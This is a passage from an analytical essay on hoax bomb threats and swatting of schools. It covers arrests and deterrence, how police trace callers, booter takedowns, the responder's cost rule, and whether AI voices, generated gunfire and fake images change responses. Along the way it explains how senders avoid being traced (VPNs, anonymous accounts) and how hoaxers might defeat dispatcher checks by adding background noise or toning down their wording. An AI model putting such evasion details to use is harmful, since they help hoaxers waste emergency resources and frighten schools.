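The rest of the argument fits hoaxes badly. A false post competes with everything else on a screen, and readers can scroll past it, but school staff cannot safely ignore a bomb threat phoned in to the office's public number. Limited attention protects the public from a flood of false news, because nobody can read it all, but it makes a flood of hoaxes more harmful, because police officers and dispatchers have to deal with every one.

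Persuading voters is also a different task from getting a school to evacuate. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effects many had predicted on the 2024 elections. One reason they give is that changing voters' minds is very hard with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. Most of the bomb threats in Klinger and Klinger's 2015–16 count emptied a school. Their count probably overstates the success rate, because a threat that nobody acted on is less likely to reach the news, but the gap is still very large. Making a principal unwilling to risk children's lives on the chance that a caller is lying is much easier than changing a voter's settled opinion. AI's failure to swing elections is therefore weak evidence about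 how much it can change q.

Cheaper production has increased output in at least one propaganda operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published considerably more afterwards, and its articles were no less credible or persuasive, according to Dolan (2025). But a propaganda site has to keep producing new articles, while a hoaxer can send one paragraph to every school in the country. Among hoaxers, only live callers have to do similar ongoing work.

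*Generative Propaganda*, an interview study with almost the same title, found that influencers and political consultants in India often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. In terms of the formula, they accepted less deception in return for a smaller s·F. Most hoaxers do not have that option, because a threat that is obviously fake will not usually empty a building.

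Another reply to the sceptics concerns the receiver's costs. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), a review of research on AI and false information, endorses an argument that checking a claim now costs prohibitively more than generating one. For hoaxes, this imbalance is much older than AI. Even the modest police bill at Lakeland Community College was thousands of times the dollar or so that a live call costs in labour. Reducing that dollar to a cent would make the ratio a hundred times worse but leave the police bill unchanged. The bill would grow only if more calls came in or each one took longer to dismiss.

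## Do arrests reduce the number of hoaxes?

The sceptics think people send so few hoaxes partly because they fear the police. If the sceptics are right, hoaxes should become rarer after well-publicized arrests.

Research on other crimes partly supports this idea. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from several decades of studies that a higher chance of capture deters people much more reliably than a longer sentence. Someone who is arrested can lose a job or their family's respect, whatever a court does later. Tougher penalties seem to add little, even when people become adults. In Florida, offending did not fall measurably when people turned 18 and began to face adult courts. In a national survey, young men thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by about five percentage points at that age, but the offending they reported showed no clear change.

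An arrest can also prevent crime without deterring anyone, because a person in a cell cannot commit most offences. Criminologists call this incapacitation. They distinguish it from general deterrence, in which the threat of punishment discourages people from offending, and specific deterrence, in which being punished discourages an offender from reoffending. Nagin finds only limited evidence that catching offenders deters others, and concludes that prison leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly increases it.

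The best evidence for deterrence involves police that would-be offenders can see. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less. Hoaxes are more like fraud than robbery, because a caller in another state never sees the local police.

### Alan Filion

Alan Filion, the Californian teenager behind the online persona Torswats, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. He was 16 when he made most of them. In January 2023 he wrote that he had first swatted someone two or three years earlier and had since turned it into a business.

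He later pleaded guilty over four of the calls. In October 2022 he threatened a mass shooting at a high school in Washington state and claimed to have planted bombs throughout it. In May 2023 he told a historically Black college in Florida that there were bombs in the walls and ceilings of its student housing, and threatened to kill everyone he saw at a religious institution in the same state. In July he called a police dispatcher in Texas, posing as a senior federal officer. He gave the officer's real address, said he had killed the officer's mother, and threatened to kill any police who came.

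A private detective named Brad Dennis was already tracking Filion. According to Longreads, Dennis had given his findings to the FBI and watched in real time as Filion set out, during a 24-hour spree, to target a school in every county in Washington. The FBI also demanded Google's records on five accounts that shared cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a browser, with a Gmail account already under investigation. According to *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen*, people using those accounts had watched videos about hoax shootings and searched for "Text to speech for phone call".

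On 15 July 2023, FBI agents searched Filion's home and took his phones and computers. He said he didn't know what they were talking about. His father pointed out that someone had recently swatted the family too, but Filion had made those calls himself, as *Serial “swatter” behind 375 violent hoaxes targeted his own home* recounts.

The swatting continued after the search. WIRED's *Teen Behind Hundreds of Swatting Attacks Pleads Guilty to Federal Charges* reports that someone was still claiming responsibility under the Torswats name in November, and the plea agreement dates Filion's last calls to January 2024. Police arrested him on Florida state charges on 18 January, and he remained in custody, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of 'Swatting' Calls*. In February 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison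 and three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had not charged every call because there were too many, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Filion* (2025).

Filion knew from 15 July that the FBI had identified him, so he had good reason to think he was likely to be caught, but he kept making calls during the six months between the search and his arrest. The calls ended only when police locked him up, which is incapacitation rather than deterrence. He may have been unusually reckless, or he may have thought that agents who left without him could not prove anything.

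### The fall in school swatting

Riedman's claim that arrests mostly ended the wave of school swatting is about many callers, not just Filion. False reports of active shooters at American schools did fall by nearly two-thirds, from 446 in the 2022–23 school year to 158 in 2023–24, according to Klinger, Klinger and Klinger's *Violent Threats and Incidents in Schools* (2024). Their organization, the Educator's School Safety Network, had found only 69 in 2018–19, according to its *Swatting incidents in American Schools*.

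Riedman's own total is much higher. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported in December 2023 that he had counted 728 swatting incidents that year, 210 of them in March. The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year* put his total for the year above 770. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, later assigned the 728 to the 2023–24 school year, which cannot be right, because K-12 Dive published the figure before that school year was half over.

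The two counts cover different periods. Riedman's total for calendar year 2023 includes both the especially bad months of February and March and the following autumn, which the Network's figures split between two school years. The Network also relies on news reports, which often described a wave of calls across a region without naming every school. It therefore thinks its 2022–23 total is too low, and Riedman's count presumably includes more of the schools it missed.

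Both counts suggest that hoaxes began to fall before Filion's arrest. The March peak came ten months before the arrest and about four months before the search of his home. If 210 of Riedman's 728 incidents happened in March, the other months averaged about 47, even with February included. Campus Safety Magazine reported that he counted at least 51 in the first nine weeks of 2024, which is roughly 24 a month. At the average pace of 2022–23, the Network would have counted more than 200 false reports between August 2023 and the day of the arrest, but it found only 158 in the entire school year.

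Riedman does not date the other arrests he has in mind, so some may have come early enough to help start the decline. But there were arrests before the peak too. In November 2022, police in Ohio arrested an 11-year-old girl over a hoax call to a middle school, though her mother said the voice on the recording was not her daughter's. In December, officers arrested a 20-year-old man in North Carolina, alleging he had made a string of swatting calls to schools in 2021. Ohio then made false reports of this kind a felony punishable by up to 18 months in prison, Education Week reported. Two of the worst months on record followed. The most active callers may never have heard of these cases and so could not have been deterred by them.

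The fall may have other causes. The fad may have passed, dispatchers may have become harder to fool, and news coverage may have thinned. Klinger and colleagues suspect that journalists' waning interest explains much of the apparent decline in threats of violence against schools, which they count separately from swatting. They are certain that more prosecutions and stiffer penalties played some part in the drop in swatting, but they say it is hard to determine exactly why it fell so fast.

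A count by the National Association of School Resource Officers, which represents police officers who work in schools, barely fell. The association found about 30 false alarms a week in news reports from the autumn of 2023, compared with 34 in one week of the previous December, according to K-12 Dive. At 30 a week, it would have passed the Network's total for the whole school year in less than six weeks, so it must be counting many more kinds of incident. The comparison is also weak because the December figure covers only one week.

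Some callers also changed targets. Three days before the FBI searched Filion's home, Torswats announced a "Grand Offensive" against a dozen senators, according to WIRED. The Week reported that by the end of 2023, politicians and other public figures made up a growing share of swatting victims, and the total number of hoax calls seemed to be rising. Part of the drop in school hoaxes may therefore have come from callers switching to other victims.

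The arrests probably did more to keep the numbers down than to start the decline. The earlier peak did not return in 2024–25, when Filion was in custody and the Network counted 124 false reports. Even if he had made all 375 calls in 2023 and directed every one at a school, they would have made up only about half of Riedman's total. In fact, many of his calls went to places of worship, officials and private homes. Arresting one person can make a large difference only while a few people make a large share of the calls, so each arrest will prevent fewer hoaxes if easier tools spread the calling among many more people.

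### How police trace a caller

Police usually start tracing a hoax by asking the company whose service carried the call or email for the account's records, including the sign-up email address and the internet addresses the user connected from. They then ask the internet provider which customer was using one of those addresses at the time.

A careful sender can remove every link between a threat and themselves. They can use an anonymous email address and a free phone account. A virtual private network (VPN) relays their traffic through another computer and replaces their internet address with that computer's. The computer may be in a country whose authorities are slow to help, and its operator may keep no useful records. After the hoax calls of June 2026, Vermont's public safety commissioner, Jennifer Morrison, said that investigators who think they have found the right address often discover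 that "it's in another country", VTDigger reported.

Sometimes the caller is abroad. Blad (2022), in *Where Those 'Swatting' Hoaxes May Be Coming From*, reported that dozens of that autumn's hoaxes against American schools might have come from an overseas caller with an internet account based in Ethiopia. Even if American police trace such a caller, they need a foreign government to make the arrest.

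Riedman, who discussed the problem with telephone companies in 2023, says that without a second piece of data, no one can trace a call made through a VPN from an anonymous free account. Keven Hendricks, a New Jersey police investigator, disagrees with colleagues who give up when they see a VPN. Baker's *Swatting and False Emergency Calls* reports Hendricks's view that callers often make mistakes, such as forgetting to switch the VPN on or verifying an account with their real phone number. One caller used the same internet phone number for a swatting call and a DoorDash food-delivery account.

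Both men can be right. A hoaxer may leave no evidence after one careful call but has to be careful every time to make hundreds without being caught. This helps explain why the people police catch tend to be prolific. We can therefore learn little from the known cases about someone who sends one threat and never mentions it to anyone.

Senders can also expose themselves by asking for money. Riedman points out that a ransom or scam call would have to name an account for the payment, and that account would be the second piece of data. Investigators can look up the account even if nobody pays. If the sender does collect, the money has to reach a person who can spend it. Cryptocurrency makes that trail harder to follow but does not remove it. An extortionist therefore takes a larger risk than someone who only wants a school to close, in the hope of a larger gain.

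Sellers of swatting take a similar risk, because they have to advertise and get paid. A name that customers recognize also helps police connect calls that would otherwise look unrelated. Callers who want an audience leave a trail even if they charge nothing. Filion often streamed his calls live to followers, according to Baker. Senders who want only the disruption, and don't need anyone to know who caused it, leave the least to trace.

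### Ohio and Delhi

On or about 4 March 2026, someone phoned bomb threats to schools in northern Ohio. Investigators eventually linked hoax calls to at least 17 Ohio high schools. Federal agents filed a complaint on 21 May against Nathan Hayes, an 18-year-old from Sweet Home, Oregon, and a grand jury indicted him on 3 June on six counts, for which he faces up to ten years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon Man Indicted for Bomb Threats Made to Ohio Schools* (2026), Hayes used several aliases, offered swatting for sale, published a person's private details online and followed news coverage of his calls. No court had tested these allegations when the department announced the indictment. If they are true, Hayes left many leads that a quieter caller would not have left.

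The complaint came 11 weeks after the March calls, while police arrested Filion about 17 months after his spree began. Two cases are too few to show that tracing has become faster, but the Ohio case shows that calling from more than a thousand miles away offers little protection when the same federal agency can investigate in both places.

Police in Delhi had difficulty tracing senders that winter. On 13 February 2026 at least seven schools received emails announcing that the city would become Khalistan, the independent state that some Sikh separatists want, and threatening explosions. Six days later at least three schools received bomb threats and evacuated their pupils. Police found no bombs. Press Trust of India's *Delhi* (2026) quotes a senior officer as saying that senders use several layers of VPNs, switch between servers in different countries and choose encrypted email services. Investigators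 then have to ask service providers for help and sometimes go through foreign authorities, which takes time.

The Delhi police promised that the senders would be "behind bars soon", but they were still searching a week after the first emails. The FBI took 11 weeks, so the delay doesn't show that the Delhi police were less capable. Threats can easily continue during an investigation, and a sender who expects months of freedom can cause a great deal of disruption even if an arrest is likely in the end.

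### A similar crime with better records

Hoaxes are hard to count, so it helps to look at denial-of-service attacks, a similar offence that computers can record automatically. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell them to people with no technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Like hoaxes, the attacks are cheap and fairly anonymous, and many of the people behind them are young.

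Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured what happened to attacks after police and others acted against the sellers. They used decoy machines that attackers unknowingly enlisted, which gave them weekly attack counts over five years, and they checked the results against totals that the booters themselves published. Their statistical model covered June 2016 to April 2019 and took roughly this form:

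ln(expected weekly attacks) = constant + 0.010 × week number + seasonal effects + event effect

The second term means that attacks were growing by about 1 per cent a week. The event effect for the FBI's operation in December 2018 was −0.393, which means there were about 32 per cent fewer attacks than the model would otherwise have predicted (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
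|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: a court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police shut the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: a court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, amid other disruptions | −40% | 8 weeks |
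| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues found that court cases had no consistent effect. Two sentencings coincided with drops, but others, including the April 2017 prison sentence for the operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser, did not. The effect usually lasted longer when many sellers, or the place where customers found them, were closed at once than when action was taken against one seller.

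The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched those periods to events, which makes coincidences more likely. They acknowledge that other causes may explain some of the drops. But differences between countries give some support to the idea that the events affected attacks. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but more than doubled in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers presume that the increase was revenge.

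Other studies were less encouraging for the police. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which examined the December 2018 operation, also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly reopened at a new address. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022, when police seized 49 booter domains and made several arrests. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had almost no effect on the number of attacks. Every booter seized in that round came back, half of them within two days.

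The cheapest measure in the 2019 study was an advertising campaign that involved no arrests. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a common belief that using a booter was harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that customers had reassessed their risk of punishment.

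### How far the comparison goes

The findings about booter sellers apply only partly to hoax callers. A booter needs a website that customers can find and machines that can send the traffic, and police can seize both. A hoax caller needs only a free phone account, and closing it does little to stop the caller from opening another. Booter customers also seem less careful than experienced swatters, who are probably harder to catch. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers, reports that very few visitors to the seized sites used a VPN or similar disguise.

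In another respect, arrests may work better against hoaxers than shutdowns do against booters. When police shut a booter, its customers can buy attacks from a competitor. People who pay for swatting can also switch sellers, so arresting a seller may bring only a few quiet weeks. But when a caller like Filion, who also swatted for his own enjoyment, goes to prison, nobody else has a reason to make those calls for him.

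The advertising result may apply best to pupils, some of whom do not realize that a threat meant as a joke is a crime. It applies much less to someone who keeps calling after FBI agents have been in his house.

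## Does fabricated evidence make responders react more?

In the invented example of the sender's calculation, doubling the chance that a threat triggers a response raised the payoff far more than making the hoax almost free. A faked video, or gunfire in the background of a call, could raise that chance, but only if the recipients would have done less without it.

### The responder's rule

Responders face a sum of their own. They should act on a threat when

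p·L > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, L is the loss that a response would prevent if it is, and C is what the response costs. Suppose that evacuating and searching a school costs $50,000, and that doing so before a real attack would prevent harm worth $50 million. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.) The school should then evacuate if p is above $50,000 divided by $50 million, or 1 in 1,000.

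Suppose also that only 1 in 100,000 bare threats (threats that come with no evidence) is real. Evacuating over a bare threat prevents an expected loss of $500 but costs $50,000, so the school should stay open.

How much a piece of evidence changes p depends on how much more often it comes with real threats than with hoaxes, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that a threat is real by this ratio gives the new odds. If a fifth of real threats come with a video of the weapon but only one hoax in 500 does, the ratio is 100. Among ten million threats, 100 would be real. Twenty of those and about 20,000 of the hoaxes would come with a video, so about 1 in 1,000 threats with a video would be real, which is the point at which evacuating starts to be worth the money.

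A hoaxer who attaches a convincing fake can therefore get a reaction that an email alone would not. But other hoaxers can attach fakes too, and the ratio falls as more of them do.

| Share of hoaxes with a video | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a threat with a video is real | Expected loss prevented (p·L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 2% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 |
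| 20% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $500 |

Once a fifth of hoaxes come with a video, a video no longer changes the odds that a threat is real. Police then have no more reason to act on a pupil's video of a real gunman than on an anonymous email. If an even larger share of hoaxes came with a video, attaching one would make a threat less believable.

Responders may take time to notice that hoaxes now include fake videos. If 2 per cent of hoaxes already have one, a principal who trusts videos as much as before spends $50,000 to prevent an expected loss of $5,000. Senders benefit from that delay, especially the first to use a new kind of fake.

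Fabricated evidence helps hoaxers most where responders have learned to discount threats made without evidence. American schools evacuated in 79 per cent of the bomb threats that Klinger and Klinger counted in 2015–16, so even fabricated evidence that always caused an evacuation could have raised the number of evacuations by only about a quarter. In Thuringia, fewer than half of the bomb threats to schools led to an evacuation, so such evidence could more than double the number.

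### Sending everyone or sending one car

Doubts about a call rarely reduce an emergency call centre's response by much. In its report on swatting, APCO says call-takers work in a "no fail environment", where they have to act at once on reports of violent crime. According to Contact Center Pipeline, a trade magazine, their long-standing principle is "when in doubt, send them out". The Iowa Department of Public Safety lists the signs of a swatting call but still tells call-takers to treat every call as legitimate until they have proof that it isn't.

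The call-taker's incentives help explain this. Someone who ignores a report of a real shooting may have to live with the deaths that follow, while taxpayers cover the cost of a wasted response. For the call-taker, L is very large and C is close to zero, so almost any p is high enough to justify sending police. A hoaxer therefore gains little from adding fake evidence when the call alone is enough to get a response.

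But responders don't all have to go. Los Angeles police train their dispatchers to spot swatting, and when a call shows signs of it, they still have to send at least some officers, according to ABC7's *SoCal police see surge in swatting calls targeting schools, celebrities, hospitals*. In its *Anonymized Threat Response Guidance* (2024), CISA, the US federal agency for infrastructure security, advises schools to treat each threat as credible at first, choose a balanced response and be ready to scale up rapidly. It also advises them to involve the police early, because the police can judge when to do more or less.

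The responder's rule explains why both halves of that advice can be right. Suppose one patrol car and a phone call to the school office cost $200. If this response would reveal a real attack in time to prevent most of the harm, it is worth making whenever p is above 1 in 250,000. A bare threat with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real therefore justifies sending a car but not evacuating the school. Adding fake evidence to that threat can lead responders to send thirty cars instead of one.

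Riedman argues for scaling back the response when only one person reports a school shooting, and puts the chance that such a call is a hoax at 99.999999 per cent. When a pupil did open fire at Oxford High School in Michigan in 2021, the emergency call centre received more than 100 calls within a minute. Dozens of people called in the first minute of the Nashville school shooting, and the 2023 shooting at Michigan State University led to more than 2,000 calls.

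That leaves a 1 in 100 million chance of a real shooting. With L at $50 million, that chance would justify spending 50 cents. The odds are surely rhetorical, since nobody has records of 100 million such calls and Riedman would still send the first officers. Meanwhile, a supervisor would phone the school, assume the worst if nobody answered, and cancel the response if everything was normal. If the supervisor hadn't cancelled it, the first officer to arrive and find no shooting would, as fire crews do every day with false alarms.

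Another of Riedman's reasons for sending fewer police is that a large response is itself dangerous. Officers in Massachusetts and Colorado accidentally fired their guns inside occupied schools during swatting hoaxes, and officers in Michigan rammed a police car through a school's front door. C therefore includes the risk of hurting someone. Riedman also thinks swatters want to see a crowd of police, so sending fewer would take away their reason to call.

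The FBI also lists a lone call as a sign of swatting, though it advises people to consider such signs together. A real emergency also starts with a single call, but at Oxford's call rate another would follow within about a second, long before any officer could reach the school.

The test works less well for other threats. A shooting in a private house may have only one witness, and a bomb that hasn't gone off has none. Responders would probably get only one call even if the danger were real, so they have to rely more on what the caller says or sends, all of which a hoaxer can fake.

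A hoaxer could also use software to fake a crowd of witnesses by placing dozens of calls in different voices. Those calls would probably come in on a police department's non-emergency line. Hollingsworth and Demillo (2025) explain in *Waves of fake threats to colleges put students on edge* that the emergency system directs a 911 call to the centre nearest the caller, so swatters elsewhere have to use the department's ordinary number. Dozens of terrified witnesses all calling that number would be very suspicious.

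### Gunfire in the background

Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that swatters increasingly use AI to create sound effects as well as voices. Cases where the sound clearly changed what the police did are harder to find.

In the late summer of 2025, hoax callers targeted around 50 American campuses, including Kansas State University. The caller there described a man with a rifle in the library, and gunfire sounded during the call. A police major told Hollingsworth and Demillo that the gunfire "sounded like it was from a TV". The caller got the university's name wrong. The dispatcher asked him why he couldn't see the gunman if the shots were so close, and why nobody else was calling. Police still sent officers to the library, and dispatchers kept them aware that the call might be a hoax.

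The gunfire did not convince the police there, but they responded anyway. They would not say how many officers they sent, so it is impossible to tell whether a call without gunfire would have drawn fewer.

An anonymous reader who replied to Riedman thought the sound had mattered in other hoaxes, about the University of Tennessee's campuses in Chattanooga and Knoxville. The reader said that call-takers heard what resembled live gunfire, and that police will always respond to that, however few people call. The reply gives no source, but it is a plausible objection to the lone-call test, because waiting for a second caller is much harder to defend if a dispatcher can hear shots.

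In February 2023, two swatting calls targeted a high school of about 2,000 pupils and staff, the largest in Colorado's Boulder Valley district. Future Policing's *AI and Swatting* gives the district's account that the caller used an AI voice with AI-generated gunshots in the background. It doesn't explain how anyone distinguished generated gunshots from recorded ones, though the difference hardly matters to a dispatcher.

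Hoaxers could use recordings to fake evidence long before AI. In 1990 a hoaxer could have played a war film into the phone, and the shots at Kansas State may have come from something similar. APCO mentions both pre-recorded and AI-generated audio as ways to mimic distress and overcome a call-taker's scepticism. AI is more useful when the sound has to fit the conversation. The Kansas State dispatcher noticed that the shots did not match the story, and a system that produced both together might avoid that mistake. It would be even harder to use a recording to provide a second frightened voice that could answer questions.

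Call-takers already treat a lack of background noise as a clue. In a poster for emergency call centres, CISA (2024) suggests asking callers, "Why is there no noise in the background?" Hoaxers who learn of the question have a reason to add noise. If they did, background noise would no longer be strong evidence that a call is real, though call-takers could still catch careless hoaxers who left it out.

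### Voices that fooled nobody

A synthetic voice can cause disruption even if it sounds synthetic. In February 2023 a caller told police in Dubuque, Iowa, "I've placed explosives inside a local school." When the operator answered in disbelief, the caller repeated the sentence, then named Hempstead High School and gave its address. The school locked down and officers searched it. Reporters from VICE thought the voice sounded artificial, and a police spokesman confirmed that it was automated or synthesized. The caller, known as Torswats, seemed able to change what the voice said almost in real time to answer questions.

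Barry Tatum Academy in Tennessee evacuated one September after two bomb threats by voicemail, and officers and dogs searched the school. Investigators concluded that the messages appeared to be AI-generated and traced them to a student, according to WZTV's *Tennessee student arrested for allegedly making AI-generated bomb threats*. In Colorado, at least 11 schools received bomb threats by phone and email in one day, and some of the calls may have been AI-generated. Several schools brought in bomb-detection teams or started late, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Colorado Division of Homeland Security investigates school threats* (2026).

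Schools had for years reacted in the same ways to typed emails and robotic calls. In these cases AI may have disguised the caller or saved someone the embarrassment of speaking, but there is little reason to think it produced a larger response.

### Pictures

Police worried about fake video before anyone could generate it on request. As American call centres prepared to accept pictures and video, Chuck Wexler, head of the Police Executive Research Forum, told Connecticut Public (2018) that someone could send a dispatch centre a fabricated video.

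In one documented case, in October 2025, a threat against a school in Kingston, Michigan, used a pupil's photo, and officials said someone had generated the threat with AI. Police increased their presence at the district's schools on the Monday, identified the pupils involved and sent the case to the county sheriff to consider charges, according to CBS News' *Threat made against Michigan school was generated using AI, officials say*. The schools removed those pupils. The image probably added little to the police response, because extra patrols are also a common reaction to a written threat. It could have done more harm to the pupil in the photo, if people thought that pupil had made the threat.

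A picture had a larger effect in Lancaster, England. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the area on the night of 3 December 2025, an image spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to the city's Carlisle Bridge. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the bridge was intact, but 32 passenger and freight services ran late. People suspected AI, but two weeks later nobody had verified where the image came from, according to CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025).

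The image may not have been a hoax threat in the strict sense, because its maker may never have meant to stop a train. A picture may also not have been necessary. In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, transport minister Hendy (2025) said that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. If so, an anonymous call about a cracked bridge might also have stopped the trains, at least on a night when an earthquake had made cracks more likely.

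The picture probably did help in another way, because strangers who believed it passed it around until the railway heard of it, whereas a phone caller has to contact the railway. Network Rail could then check the picture against sources that the forger did not control, such as the drivers' reports, security cameras and sensors on structures that Hendy lists. Such evidence stays useful however good the fakes become, although checking it can still take time.

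### Can listeners recognize a synthetic voice?

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game to test whether people could tell real speech from fake. Players heard one clip at a time, with an even chance that it was genuine. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players recognized 71.2 per cent of the fakes, slightly below the 72.9 per cent in a similar 2021 game. But they correctly accepted only 64.1 per cent of the genuine recordings, compared with 72.7 per cent in the earlier game.

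People seem to have become more suspicious of real voices. The comparison is imperfect because the players chose to take part and some of the genuine recordings came from collections that did not exist in 2021. But a more controlled experiment also found that people doubted genuine voices more when the fakes were better. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 genuine and 40 synthetic voices to each of two groups of 50 people in Britain. One group heard generic AI voices among the genuine ones and judged 81 per cent of the genuine voices to be human. The other group heard clones, which are synthetic copies of particular speakers, and judged only 62 per cent of the same genuine recordings to be human.

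These results also give a likelihood ratio for the judgment that a voice sounds human. The ratio is the share of genuine voices that listeners accept as human divided by the share of synthetic voices they accept as human.

| Test | Genuine voices judged human | Synthetic voices judged human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 72.7% | 27.1% | 2.7 |
| Online game, 2026 | 64.1% | 28.8% | 2.2 |
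| Online game, 2026, commercial systems only | 64.1% | 38.7% | 1.7 |
| British listeners, generic AI voices | 81% | 41% | 2.0 |
| British listeners, voice clones | 62% | 58% | 1.1 |

In the school example, evidence needed a likelihood ratio of 100 to justify an evacuation. A ratio of 2 would only raise the chance that a threat is real from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. Even 2 is too high, because many hoaxers still use their own voices and therefore sound human.

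Dismissing a real call as fake would be worse than believing a fake one. In 2026, players in a detection game called more than a third of genuine recordings fake. A dispatcher who hung up on every voice that sounded synthetic might abandon many real callers, including some who use speech devices because they cannot talk. The game probably exaggerates that risk, because dispatchers listen for details such as an address, while the players were listening for flaws and knew that about half the clips were fake.

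Realistic AI voices may make hoax calls harder to recognise. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to judge whether the speakers in 16 short clips of scam calls were human or AI. Half were AI, and participants were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had put the same "uh"s and hesitations into both versions of each script. The sample is tiny, and the human speakers were reading aloud, which may have made them sound artificial. Still, the result casts some doubt on the FBI's advice to be wary of callers who sound calm or scripted, because software can now add panic and stumbles.

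A voice can also be persuasive without passing as human. Lavan and colleagues report that, before anyone mentioned AI, British listeners who heard generic AI voices rated them slightly more trustworthy than real human voices, at 57.9 against 53.8 out of 100. They also found the AI voices more dominant.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners recognized AI voices as AI only about 60 per cent of the time. Listeners in the same study thought a clone and the original speaker were the same person 80 per cent of the time, which is the figure given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The second result matters when someone imitates a relative, but an anonymous caller to a school doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular.

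Training has helped people detect fake speech only a little. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73 per cent of fakes and did only slightly better after hearing examples first. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that after brief training, listeners' brains responded to subtle differences between real and synthetic speech, but the listeners still could not tell them apart. Players of the online game, who learned the answer after every clip, improved from 67 per cent in their first five rounds to 71 per cent after more than fifteen. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up.

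The detection software that Müller and Choong ran alongside the game did much better. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time, though such detectors often fail on speech systems they were not trained on. A reliable detector would help a call centre recognize a synthetic voice, but it could not distinguish a hoaxer using his own voice from a frightened witness.

### Can experts recognize a bluff?

Police and schools sometimes consult threat assessment professionals, who specialize in judging whether a person is likely to become violent. In *Assessing Threats of Violence*, Geurts, Granhag and colleagues compared 44 of these professionals with 44 students and 45 laypeople. Everyone read the same three fictitious cases, about a violent partner, a man angry with a government minister and a troubled employee, and rated how far each of 57 details raised or lowered the risk.

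The three groups' ratings were very similar. Professionals agreed with each other more, splitting on whether a detail raised or lowered the risk in only 3 of 51 cases, compared with 14 for laypeople. But the cases were invented, so there was no true outcome to show whether the professionals were also more accurate. They had a clearer advantage when asked what else they would want to know. They requested more of the information that research links to violence, such as whether the person had prepared for an attack, and asked about a wider range of subjects.

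That skill helps least with an anonymous hoax, because nobody knows whose preparations to investigate. *Assessment procedures in anonymously written threats of harm* notes that little is known about how experts judge a threat from the message alone.

In *Eliciting information from people who pose a threat*, Geurts, Ask and colleagues had 179 participants communicate a threat that they either did or did not intend to carry out. Geurts's doctoral thesis, *Interviewing to assess and manage threats of violence*, reports that in two of her studies, bluffers gave more information in reply to specific questions than people who meant their threats, especially about how they would carry them out.

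The FBI treats vague details as a sign of a hoax, which seems to contradict this finding, but the two concern different situations. Someone planning an attack has a reason to keep the plan secret, while someone who witnesses a shooting wants to tell the police everything. A detailed report of an attack in progress may therefore deserve more belief, but a detailed threat of a future attack may not. Hoaxers who ask a language model to add technical details to an emailed bomb threat could be making it look more like a bluff, at least to readers who know this research, which most principals don't.

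The wording of a threat may also offer clues about whether its writer will act. In *Perseus's Shield*, Hurt (2025) examined 14 real threat texts and found more hostility in those whose writers did not go on to violence. Fourteen texts are far too few to guide a decision about evacuation, and a hoaxer who read the study could tell a chatbot to tone down the anger.

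## Does personalization help someone who only wants disruption?

In November 2026, schools in Northern Ireland received identical threats by email. For a fraction of a cent each, AI could have written a separate threat for every school, naming the principal and mentioning something that had happened there that week. Nobody can ethically test whether such details would make more schools evacuate, but researchers have measured their effect in phishing, in which someone poses as a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or give away a password. Like hoax threats, phishing emails are deceptive and cost almost nothing to send. Phishing tailored to a particular recipient is called spear phishing.

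### What personal details add to phishing

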